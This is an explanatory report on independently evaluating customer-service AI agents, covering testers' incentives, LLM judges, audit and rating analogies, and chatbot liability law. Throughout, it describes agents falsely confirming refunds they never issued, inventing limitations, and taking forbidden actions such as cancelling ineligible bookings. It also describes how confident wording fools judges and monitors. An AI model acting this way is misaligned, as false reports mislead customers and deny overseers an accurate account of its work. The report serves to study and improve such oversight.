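Buyers also seem to prefer independent evaluation. G2's *We put 10 AI support agents to work at the same company* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 buyers, in which 73% put the most trust in open research or independent test labs and 11% in tests published by vendors. G2, a software review site, has an interest in this result because it runs independent tests itself, but the gap is wide.

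### Five parts of independence

The word "independent" means little by itself. The product description on G2's *Fin* page claims that Fin beat its competitors in "independent tests", but it doesn't name the tester. A buyer could ask five questions about any such test:

- Who sets the scope? A vendor that chooses the tasks can leave out refunds that need a supervisor's approval.
- Who pays? A tester that depends on the vendor's fee has a reason to keep the vendor happy.
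- Who grants access? A tester that gets only transcripts can't look up the refund.
- Who may publish? If the vendor can hold back a bad report, only good ones will appear.
- Who can end the contract? A tester that expects to lose next year's work may soften this year's findings.

Strength on four of these doesn't make up for weakness on the fifth. An evaluator with its own money, its own tests and full freedom to publish can't tell whether the $240 was sent unless it can see the ledger. An auditor who sees every record but reports only to the shop doesn't help the shop's insurer.

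Evaluators can do some tests without a company's permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Several had no company involvement, including those of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. The nearest equivalent in customer service is a mystery shopper, who buys something, asks the agent for a refund and checks whether the money reaches a bank account. This method is slow and can't detect whether the agent invented an approval, but it lets the shopper see the outcome without asking either company for its records.

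### Certification under AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. It has 51 requirements, according to a consultancy's AWS Marketplace listing, *axigetik*. Auditors review a company's controls once a year, and technical tests are run at least quarterly.

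According to Schellman, an audit firm, AIUC first helps a company seeking certification close any gaps, which can mean rewriting policies or changing the software. AIUC then tests the agent with simulated attacks, and finally an auditor judges the evidence against the standard. Schellman says it only assesses and doesn't advise. *AIUC-1* (2026), a wiki page, reports that Schellman became the first accredited auditor for the standard in February 2026 and that AIUC itself issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers a similar combination of attack tests and audit.

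The auditor is therefore separate from the team that fixes the agent, but AIUC, which does the testing, is not. It helps with the repairs, tests the repaired agent and decides whether to certify it. If the agent fails after AIUC has advised on it, the failure also casts doubt on that advice.

AIUC's answer is to tie testing to insurance. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, argues that a tester whose work supports an insurance policy has "skin in the game", because a careless certificate can lead to claims. That is an advantage over an ordinary certifier, provided that AIUC's own income falls when claims come in. But the incentive applies only to losses that lead to claims. If a customer never notices the missing $240, they don't complain, so the shop has no loss to report and the insurer never finds out.

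The larger problem is the scope of the technical tests. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the main risks they cover as hallucinations, prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* adds weak escalation controls as a risk in customer service. Neither list includes false confirmations. A test for unsafe tool calls would miss many of them, because the agent never made the call. A hallucination test could catch them, but only if the tester compared the agent's statement with the records. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has issued the refunds it confirms.

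According to Plushcap's *Intercom achieves AIUC-1 certification*, Intercom, the maker of Fin, was among the first companies to meet the standard.

### Published scores on G2

Fin has also taken G2's test, which comes much closer to measuring the problem. Extending the method of tau2-bench, G2 built a simulated company with customers, orders, a written support policy and 38 tools, including one for refunds. G2 connects each vendor's finished product to this company and gives every agent the same 50 tasks. Language models score the agent's accuracy, relevance and compliance with policy, and a separate check verifies whether the required outcomes happened in the underlying systems.

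In August 2026, G2 published results for ten agents, with overall scores from 34% to 97%. Its list of recurring failures includes "taking the wrong action while reporting success", which is a false confirmation. So an outside tester has found the fault in products on sale, not only in models on a research benchmark. But G2 doesn't state in its summary how often it happened or which agents did it.

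In its public result, Fin passed an average of 33.5 of the 50 tasks over two runs and earned 168 of 250 points. Its 67% pass rate happens to match the average resolution rate that Fin advertises, but the two rates measure different things. The sample of 50 tasks is small, so the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

G2 displays three of Fin's graded conversations, all passes. In one, a customer asks about a pending request. Fin answers most of the questions, then says it couldn't find more information and suggests that the customer rephrase. Two graders disagreed about whether this reply was false. One gave the conversation full marks for accuracy, while the other took off two points of five for breaking policy, partly because Fin was "fabricating a false limitation". A buyer would learn far more from a published failure in which Fin got a refund wrong than from these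 passes.

According to G2's *Agent Evaluations*, vendors see their results before publication and can point out setup mistakes, which G2 fixes before rerunning the test, but they can't change a score. The tests are free to vendors for now, but G2 plans to introduce paid ones. G2 also sells marketing services to the vendors it lists, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with them even while the tests are free.

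Vendors can also decline to be evaluated, as Decagon, one of the best-known sellers of customer-service agents, did. G2's *Salesforce Agentforce for CX* page is marked "Not evaluated" and shows Salesforce's own performance claims instead. Vendors may have good reasons to decline, but those that expect a low score have the strongest reason, so the published range of scores may make the market look better than it is.

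An earlier program on the same site was run by a separate company, Swept AI. G2's *AI Agent Evaluations* lists 14 customer-service agents that Swept AI had tested by May 2026 and calls the method experimental. Two named results, which appear to come from this program, are far apart:

| Measure | Gorgias | Zendesk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 52 | 96 | 66 |
| Response accuracy | 61% | 96% | 73% |
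| Correct escalations | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Turns to resolution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

G2's *Gorgias AI Agent Performance* is the clearest case of a public outside test that gave a named agent a poor mark, and G2's *Zendesk for Customer Service AI Agent Performance* reports a contrasting result. However, the tests averaged exactly one turn, which suggests that each was a single question and answer. The escalation scores of 0% and 100% suggest that very few tests covered escalation, perhaps only one per agent. Neither page reports whether the agent did what it said it had done.

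Gorgias has published better figures than the outside score. G2's *Gorgias* page reports that its agent handled 316 of 427 conversations (74%) without a human, and marks the figure "Not independently verified by G2". The two tests had different questions, dates and measures, so the gap between their results is not necessarily due to self-interest. An agent can also handle a conversation without a human and still falsely confirm that it has done what the customer asked.

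Swept AI also had a product to sell, which G2's *Swept Platform Reviews* describes as a supervision platform that detects and prevents failures in AI agents. A company selling such a product benefits when tests find that agents need supervision, so it might be biased toward harsh scores. But it also has a reason to be lenient, because it benefits if the vendors it tests become customers.

### Monitoring firms

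Monitoring firms check live conversations rather than staged ones. Cyara, which tests call centers, launched a monitoring service on November 2, 2026. The announcement, The Agile Brand Guide's *Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust Platform to Provide Independent Proof of Quality* (2026), promises independent proof of quality for every live conversation, whether the agent is human or AI.

CMSWire's *Proving AI Agents are Ready for Customers* reports that Cyara works with more than 450 enterprises and with products from over 55 AI agent vendors.

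Cyara says it grades conversations "independently, against your policies, not the vendor's". A shop worried about inflated resolution rates would value that independence from the vendor. But the shop pays Cyara, supplies the policies, opens its systems and decides who sees the scores. Such a check is of little use to customers or regulators. For example, an agent that misled customers because the shop's policy required it would pass.

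Cyara's listed customers also include Salesforce, Amazon, Microsoft and Zoom, which all sell customer-service software. They may use Cyara only for their own support lines, but Cyara would still risk losing a customer if it published a poor result for one of their products.

The table compares the four services. Companies buy AIUC-1 certification and Cyara's monitoring voluntarily, which explains the entries on payment and withdrawal.

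| | AIUC-1 | Swept AI's tests | G2's own tests | Cyara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the scope | AIUC | Swept AI | G2 | Deploying company's policies |
| Pays | Company seeking the certificate | Not stated | No charge to vendors yet | Deploying company |
| Grants access | Company seeking the certificate | Not stated | Vendor | Deploying company |
| Publishes | AIUC issues the certificate | G2 | G2, after the vendor's review | Deploying company decides |
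| Can withdraw | Company seeking the certificate | Not stated | Vendor, by declining | Deploying company |

G2's own tests are the best in the table, but none of the services gives an outsider both access to a live shop's ledger and the right to publish what it finds.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The case for an independent evaluator holds only if independence changes what evaluators report. The best evidence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

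Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They picked about half at random and changed the terms of the audits there:

1. Chance, rather than the factory, decided which auditor each factory got.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Other engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
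4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations in response, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

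Some auditors worked under the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so better training would not have fixed the problem.

The Gujarat trial changed several of the auditors' terms at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It would not prove that an AI certifier's reports were honest if the certifier was paid from a central fund but nobody repeated its tests. Gujarat also had a regulator that required the audits and could assign the auditors. No comparable body does this for customer-service agents, although a large buyer or a group of insurers could assign evaluators as a condition of doing business.

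Repeating a test is harder when the software changes every week. If one team tests an agent in March and another repeats the test in April, a different result may mean only that the vendor has updated the agent. The vendor would have to keep the old version running for the second team. Checks on past conversations, however, are easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a second evaluator can still compare the transcript and ledger entry for a March refund in April, when the smoke measured in March would be gone.

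### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to certification, because a company that wants to sell bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until it switched to charging issuers in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterward, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had more to gain from giving higher ratings. Because Moody's ratings served as a benchmark, it is unlikely that the bonds had become safer, though this was not a randomized trial.

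Other evidence is more favorable to the rating agencies. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2003) studied about 2,000 rating changes, found little sign that agencies delayed downgrades to please issuers, and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more.

Reputation probably restrains certifiers of AI agents less than it restrains credit rating agencies. Every investor finds out when a highly rated company stops paying its debts, and the agency that rated it looks foolish. But if a certified agent falsely confirms a refund, perhaps only the customer finds out, weeks later, and blames the shop. Certifiers would have more to fear if somebody regularly published records of false confirmations by the agents they certified.

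Who pays an evaluator may also affect how quickly it updates its ratings. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which is paid by issuers, with Rapid Ratings, which is paid by subscribers, and found that Moody's was slower to downgrade companies heading for default. Speed matters more for software than for bonds, because a bond rating that is a few months late may still be useful, but an agent can go through a dozen releases in that time.

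Charging buyers instead of vendors would remove the conflict, but each buyer might wait for another to pay. One common explanation for the agencies' switch is that investors had begun to share ratings without paying for them. An evaluation of Fin or Zendesk that one shop paid for would likewise be useful to its competitors.

### Access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The developers of the most advanced AI models have opened their systems to outsiders more than customer-service vendors have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

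OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI also let outside teams apply their own methods in earlier testing.

METR is also unusually independent in its funding. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it does take free access and usage credits from the companies it assesses. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

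The right to publish has been harder to secure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The October terms at Anthropic are better for readers, because the company must now justify specific cuts rather than approve what is published.

Even so, the comparison with bank examiners is limited, because a bank can't refuse to be examined, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI offered access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it. METR itself said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

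A similar arrangement in customer service would need at least two companies to grant access. Anthropic can give METR access to its own systems, but an agent's vendor can't give an evaluator access to a shop's payment account. The vendor's contract with the shop could grant that access in advance.

### Cost, secrecy, privacy and updates

Outside checks are expensive and cover few conversations. G2 assigned 2,150 conversations across ten agents, about as many as Fin's agent resolves in 22 minutes. Small shops could hardly afford even that. They could share the cost of testing a common product, as G2's simulated company in effect allows, but a shared test won't find a fault in one shop's own connection to its payment processor. An evaluator could look for such faults by checking a random sample of the shop's refunds. Gujarat's engineers likewise repeated only a sample of the measurements, and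 no auditor knew which ones they would choose.

Vendors also worry about trade secrets, but an evaluator can check a refund from the transcript and related records, without seeing the model's internal workings or the vendor's source code. Where an evaluator does see something confidential, it can tell readers how that affected its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version omits, and METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. A contract for customer-service agents could let the vendor remove details of how its software works from the published report, but not the number of false confirmations.

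Privacy is a stronger objection, because attackers target evaluators too. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a later incident, probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. G2 avoids the risk by inventing its customers, but it therefore learns nothing about a real shop's ledger. An evaluator of live conversations could work on the shop's own computers and take away only counts and a few anonymized examples. This protects customers better than sending out copies, but the shop must not be able to choose which records the evaluator sees.

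The hardest objection is that results become outdated. If a vendor releases an update every week, a quarterly test covers about one version in thirteen. The shop can also change the agent's instructions or tools without the vendor releasing anything. G2 acknowledges this and calls its evaluation "a dated snapshot, not a permanent label". It aims to repeat its tests several times a year, or sooner after a major change, and keeps most of its tasks private so that vendors can't tune their agents to them.

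More frequent testing would help, and much of it could be automated. An evaluator could keep a private set of refund and cancellation tasks and run them on every release, with people reviewing only the failures. Between releases, it could compare a random sample of live confirmations with the ledger. The certificate would name the version and the shop's configuration, and would lapse if either changed without a new test. A vendor that updates weekly might find this burdensome, but a buyer would know which agent the certificate describes.

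## Whether a false confirmation can be found by reading the transcript

Most checks on customer-service agents consist of reading transcripts. The vendor's software scores all of them, human quality reviewers read a sample, and many outside evaluators get nothing else. An outsider can find a false confirmation without access to the shop's accounts if it shows in the text. Otherwise, an outsider with only transcripts does no better than the vendor at finding it, and access to other records matters more than who pays the evaluator.

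A transcript can mean the messages alone, or the messages together with the tool calls and their results. The messages alone don't show whether the $240 refund was issued, because the agent's sentence reads the same either way. A reader who also has the tool calls and results could see that the agent never requested a refund, or that the request returned an error, but might overlook it.

### Five language models as judges

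Companies usually use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads a conversation or action log and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges on about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half of them false confirmations and half genuine successes. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false confirmation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

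The judges saw the tool calls and results as well as the messages. Advani also tried removing the agent's closing message, removing everything the agent wrote, adding a checklist, and asking for a turn-by-turn review. Three of the judges also got the benchmark's task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken. The table gives the AUROC for four of these conditions.

| Judge | Full conversation | No closing message | No text from the agent | With task specification |
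|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt. The margin of error at this sample size is about 0.08 either way, so only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly did better than guessing, and the improvement was small.

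Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) offers a different explanation for a similar result on the original tau-bench, where a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.48. Some tau-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as one where the agent left something out, and a judge can't tell from the transcript which one it was.

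Each explanation is probably right for some cases. A log with no refund request is ambiguous to a reader who doesn't know whether the customer was owed a refund. But a judge with the list of expected actions only has to compare it with the tool calls, and the three judges that had the list still did badly. Some of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, because a few of the confirmations labeled false may have been true statements about part of a task.

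### Whether confident wording sways judges

According to Advani, the judges fail because they take confident language as evidence of success. The best support comes from comparing false confirmations with failures that the agent admitted. All of these runs had failed, but the judges consistently rated the admitted failures as more likely to have failed (AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30). A vendor that tuned its agent on these scores could therefore be training it to make false confirmations.

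Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the closing message, or everything the agent wrote, raised the scores only slightly. The judges also did poorly on the AppWorld coding agents, which write no closing message. The best score there was 0.54, and the judges seemed to treat a long list of calls as a sign that the work was done.

Other tests have produced mixed results on how much an agent's own account affects judges. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly varied whether judges of coding work saw the agent's final message, and found no measurable effect on how often they accepted failed work. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) found a large effect in video generation. When three open-weight judges also read the agent's account of what it had made, they accepted 78% to 90% of clips in which the requested event was visibly missing. The strongest closed models did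 not make this mistake. Newer judges may therefore be harder to mislead this way, but neither test used customer-service conversations.

### A classifier that counts phrases

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers, which count the words and two-word phrases in a closing message and learn which ones are more common in false confirmations than in successes. One scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge.

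When each could flag 10% of the conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false confirmations and the best judge found 13%. These figures overstate the classifier's advantage because the two were tested on different sets. False confirmations made up about 7% of the classifier's set, so a perfect classifier could have found all of them within its 10%. They made up nearly half of the judge's set, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 22%. Flagging conversations at random would have found 10% in either set, so the judge was only a little better than chance.

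The figure of 0.83 is also less impressive than it looks, because telecom supplied 44% of the successes but only 15 of the 616 false confirmations. A program that could only recognize telecom conversations would therefore score about 0.71. The classifier's most useful phrases included "refund of" and "order has", which probably help it distinguish shopping from phone repair as well as true confirmations from false ones.

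When Advani trained the classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new business brought one classifier back to about 0.8. But somebody has to check a few hundred conversations against that business's records to label those examples.

Another weakness is that the labels came from a phrase search, so every false confirmation in the data contains a completion phrase, while a genuine success need not. This gives an advantage to a classifier that reads wording. Advani checked for this by hiding the 30 most useful phrases, which barely changed the result, and by training on everything except the closing message, which lowered the score only from 0.934 to 0.924. Those checks suggest that the result doesn't depend much on particular words, but they don't remove the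 clue that the topic gives. The test also left out honest and ambiguous failures, which a live system would have to score too.

In a final test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success. This changed the classifier's verdict in 10 of the 50 cases, and the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 each. A change to "false confirmation" would be correct, because the rewriting turned each honest failure into one. Advani treats the changes as a sign of weakness, but the counts don't show how many were correct. They do suggest that an agent's style affects its score even when its actions stay the same.

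### How many flags would be right

A detector that works well on a benchmark can produce mostly false alarms in live service, where false confirmations may be much rarer. Take 10,000 conversations with the same mix as Advani's test data:

1. About 700 of them (7%) are false confirmations, and the classifier finds 72% of those, or about 504.
2. It flags 1,000 conversations in all, so the other 496 flags are false alarms. Half the flags are right.
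3. The false alarms come from 9,300 genuine successes, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5.3%.

Suppose that only 1% of a shop's conversations contain a false confirmation and that the classifier has the same error rates as before. In 10,000 conversations, it finds 72 of the 100 false confirmations. It also wrongly flags 5.3% of the other 9,900, or about 528. Only 72 of its 600 flags, or 12%, are correct.

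| True rate of false confirmations | Flags per 10,000 conversations | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,000 | 504 | 50% |
| 1% | about 600 | 72 | 12% |
| 0.1% | about 540 | 7 | 1% |

A flag alone is therefore weak evidence against an agent, and a published "false confirmation rate" based on flags could be several times too high. The classifier is still useful for deciding which orders to look up. At a true rate of 1%, checking 600 random orders against the ledger would find about six false confirmations, compared with 72 among the 600 flagged orders.

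### Newer judges

Several generations of models have come out since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of Advani's judges. Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that judges have become good at assessing outcomes they can see but are still unreliable about those they can't.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges assessed agents on website tasks using a record of each step and the text of the final page. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored about 0.92 and Claude Opus about 0.93, far above anything in Advani's test. Some of the improvement must come from better models and different tasks, but the final page also often shows whether the task succeeded. The judges were poor at noticing side effects. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for phone apps. The best of 30 judges were right about 88% to 95% of the time, and one listed cause of error, changes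 that don't appear on the screen, such as a deletion from a database, would also apply to refunds.

Customer-service results are worse. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own grading only 56.2% of the time. A vendor that tested its judge only by running it twice would have missed this disagreement.

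Human reviewers confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as canceling a reservation that didn't qualify. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was shown. A stronger model passed six. When it was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the correct conversations. A simple rule also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one, but it depends on the benchmark's answer key, so a live shop couldn't use it as it stands.

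In Im's 11 cases, the agent did cancel the reservation, so these are wrong actions, not false completion claims. They most resemble a refund sent without approval.

Mohammadi (2026) tested something closer to a false confirmation in *trajectory-judge*. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk, took correct runs and added one fault to each. For four of the six kinds of fault, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, the agent's reply to the customer stayed the same. A judge model given only the customer's request and the reply could not tell these runs from the correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of the faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

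Another kind of fault added an invented statement to an otherwise true reply. One such statement was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", in a run where no subscription appeared. The judge that saw every step caught one of the four invented statements all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It had the record that would have exposed them, but it passed runs after finding the tool calls in order and hardly ever compared those calls with what the agent said.

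The judge was a small model, and Mohammadi did not ask it to find support for each sentence of the reply, which might have helped. Even so, the result shows that evaluators can't assume a judge with the tool-call log will automatically check the closing message against it.

Judges also make different mistakes with different agents, which can distort vendor rankings. Li compared two customer-service agents on 155 tau-bench tasks. One was nine percentage points better according to the database, but one of the four judges scored the other higher because that judge penalized a procedural habit that the benchmark ignores. Correcting a judge with results from an older agent may not help. In Li's coding tests, it raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

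### Judges that can see the database

Some graders also get the records. Yang and colleagues' MultiVerse benchmark checks each run in up to four ways. A program tests the final records for fixed requirements, such as whether the agent sent exactly one message. Three LLM judges, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, then check the changes to the database, the closing message and the agent's compliance with its instructions. A run succeeds only if it passes every check that applies.

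People reviewed the judges' work on 200 runs:

| What the judge examines | Agreement with reviewers | Bad runs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes, compared with a reference solution | 97.5% | 5 of 86 |
| Closing message, compared with a reference reply | 92% | 6 of 38 |
| Compliance with instructions | 100% | 0 of 47 |

The judge that read the closing message was the weakest of the three. It made some of its mistakes because it assessed a claim without the evidence needed to check it. Most of the errors didn't change the result, because another check failed the run anyway. Correcting all of them would have changed the result of eight of the 200 runs, six of which had wrongly counted as successes.

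In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks the agent to record a customer's extra order of bread rolls and croissants and to text her afterward. The user doesn't give the quantities, which should be 6 and 24. In one run, the agent enters one of each without asking, then tells the user that the order is in the tracker and texts the customer that it has "successfully added" the items. Neither message mentions a quantity, so neither looks wrong. The agent also follows all five of its instructions. The run fails only because the program and the database judge compare the entries with the right numbers.

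The audit probably overstates the judges' accuracy a little, since the reviewers saw a judge's verdict and explanation before giving their own. The judges also had a reference solution for each task, which is a larger problem because real customer requests don't come with one.

A false completion claim is easier to check than most failures because an evaluator can tell from the claim what the records should contain. The evaluator can therefore compare claims with the shop's ledger each night without a reference solution.

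Giving the records to a judge works less well. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that read only transcripts missed 37 of 96 safety violations. In a smaller comparison, the judge missed the same 12 violations with or without the complete server logs. The benchmark therefore uses fixed rules wherever it can, and a judge only for the rest. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its program replays the successful tool results to reconstruct the customer's cart, and a judge handles only questions of meaning and quality. Like Maxwell's software, a replay can't detect when a tool wrongly reports success.

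*AJ-Bench* (2026) gives the judge its own tools and instructs it to inspect the current state of the system. For a refund, that would mean letting the judge query the payment ledger.

### Verdicts from a shortened record

An evaluator who does get the tool-call log may not get all of it. Software often shortens an agent's history to save space, and a vendor may prefer to share a summary. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured what this does to a judge. They took about 2,200 cases from four existing benchmarks, had seven models judge the full records, and then showed the same models shortened versions of the same runs. Of the verdicts that had been correct, this share became wrong or unusable:

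- 31.0% when the record merged several steps into one.
- 30.9% when another agent had done part of the work and the record gave only its result.
- 20.3% when a marker replaced the older part of the history.

When the record merged steps, judges that only gave a verdict switched to a wrong one in 15.8% of cases and almost never declined to answer. Judges that had to cite their evidence switched to a wrong verdict in 10.6% of cases and gave no usable verdict in another 24.0%. The second pattern is much better for an evaluator, who will request the full record if a verdict is missing but will put a wrong verdict in the report.

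Restoring the missing evidence corrected 85.5% of the failures, but not all of that improvement came from the evidence. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same shortened record corrected 23% to 33%, so some verdicts were unstable. Restoring only the names and order of the steps corrected 34% to 54%, and restoring the full record corrected 74% to 83%.

None of the four benchmarks is a collection of customer-service conversations, so their percentages may not apply here. But the same thing could happen with the $240 refund if the main agent passes refunds to a separate payments agent. The record may then contain only the reply "refund completed". The payments agent's own log would show whether the request was missing, returned an error or was entered as $2.40, so an evaluator would have to ask for that log too.

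## What courts, regulators, insurers and buyers accept as proof

An evaluator with the right logs can usually establish whether a supervisor approved the $240 refund and whether the processor sent it. But no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a company to hire an evaluator for an ordinary customer-service agent. Courts decide individual disputes on the evidence the parties bring. Consumer regulators have mostly focused on whether customers know they are talking to software and can reach a person. Stricter demands tend to come from contracts, and depend on what an insurer or a large buyer can get the other side to sign.

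### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A link in the same message led to a page that said customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, and applied for the discount the next day. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

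Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims body in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of *negligent misrepresentation*, for which a customer must prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
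4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Rivers also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

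Moffatt's main evidence was a screenshot. An Air Canada employee had also admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline had better records, but it lost partly because it didn't produce them. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that this evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the figure of about $380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

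The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. Rivers decided it on written submissions, and the tribunal may accept evidence that a court would not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

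Moffatt is still the case people cite. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) begins its account of companies' liability with it. No later published ruling appears to decide what happens when an agent falsely claims to have done something, rather than misstates a policy.

### Whether "refund processed" binds the shop

Suppose first that the shop owed the customer the $240 anyway, because the parcel never came. The customer can then claim the money under the sale contract, and the agent's message mainly serves as evidence that the shop agreed. The customer might add a claim for losses the message caused, such as an overdraft fee.

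A customer who had no right to a refund would find it harder to claim the $240. Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put people where they would have been without the false statement, and this customer would not have had the money then either. Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had promised, but had also bought tickets because of that promise. A customer who did nothing after reading "your refund has been processed" has little loss to show, and would have to argue instead that the message committed the shop to pay.

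One route is *apparent authority*, which is what the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe its agent may do, as distinct from actual authority, which is what the company has permitted. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that a branded chat window in an official support channel creates that belief, because customers can't know which promises the company has authorized. The shop's rule that a supervisor must approve refunds above $200 would be a weak defense because customers can't see it.

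An agent can't create its own authority merely by claiming to have it, so "my supervisor has approved this" adds little to the customer's case. The shop's decision to put the agent in charge of refunds does help. The customer must also reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Hinojosa retells a Reddit post from February 2026 about a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour talking a chatbot up to an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner canceled the order and returned the deposit. A customer who had asked one ordinary question and received one clear answer would have a far better case.

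Hinojosa is arguing for what courts should do. Moffatt supports the result but not the theory of apparent authority, since Rivers did not decide the case on that basis. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as a legal agent. That probably helps customers, because a company can't blame its own tool as if it were a separate party. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, also allows an automated system to form a contract with a person even if nobody at the company reviewed what it did.

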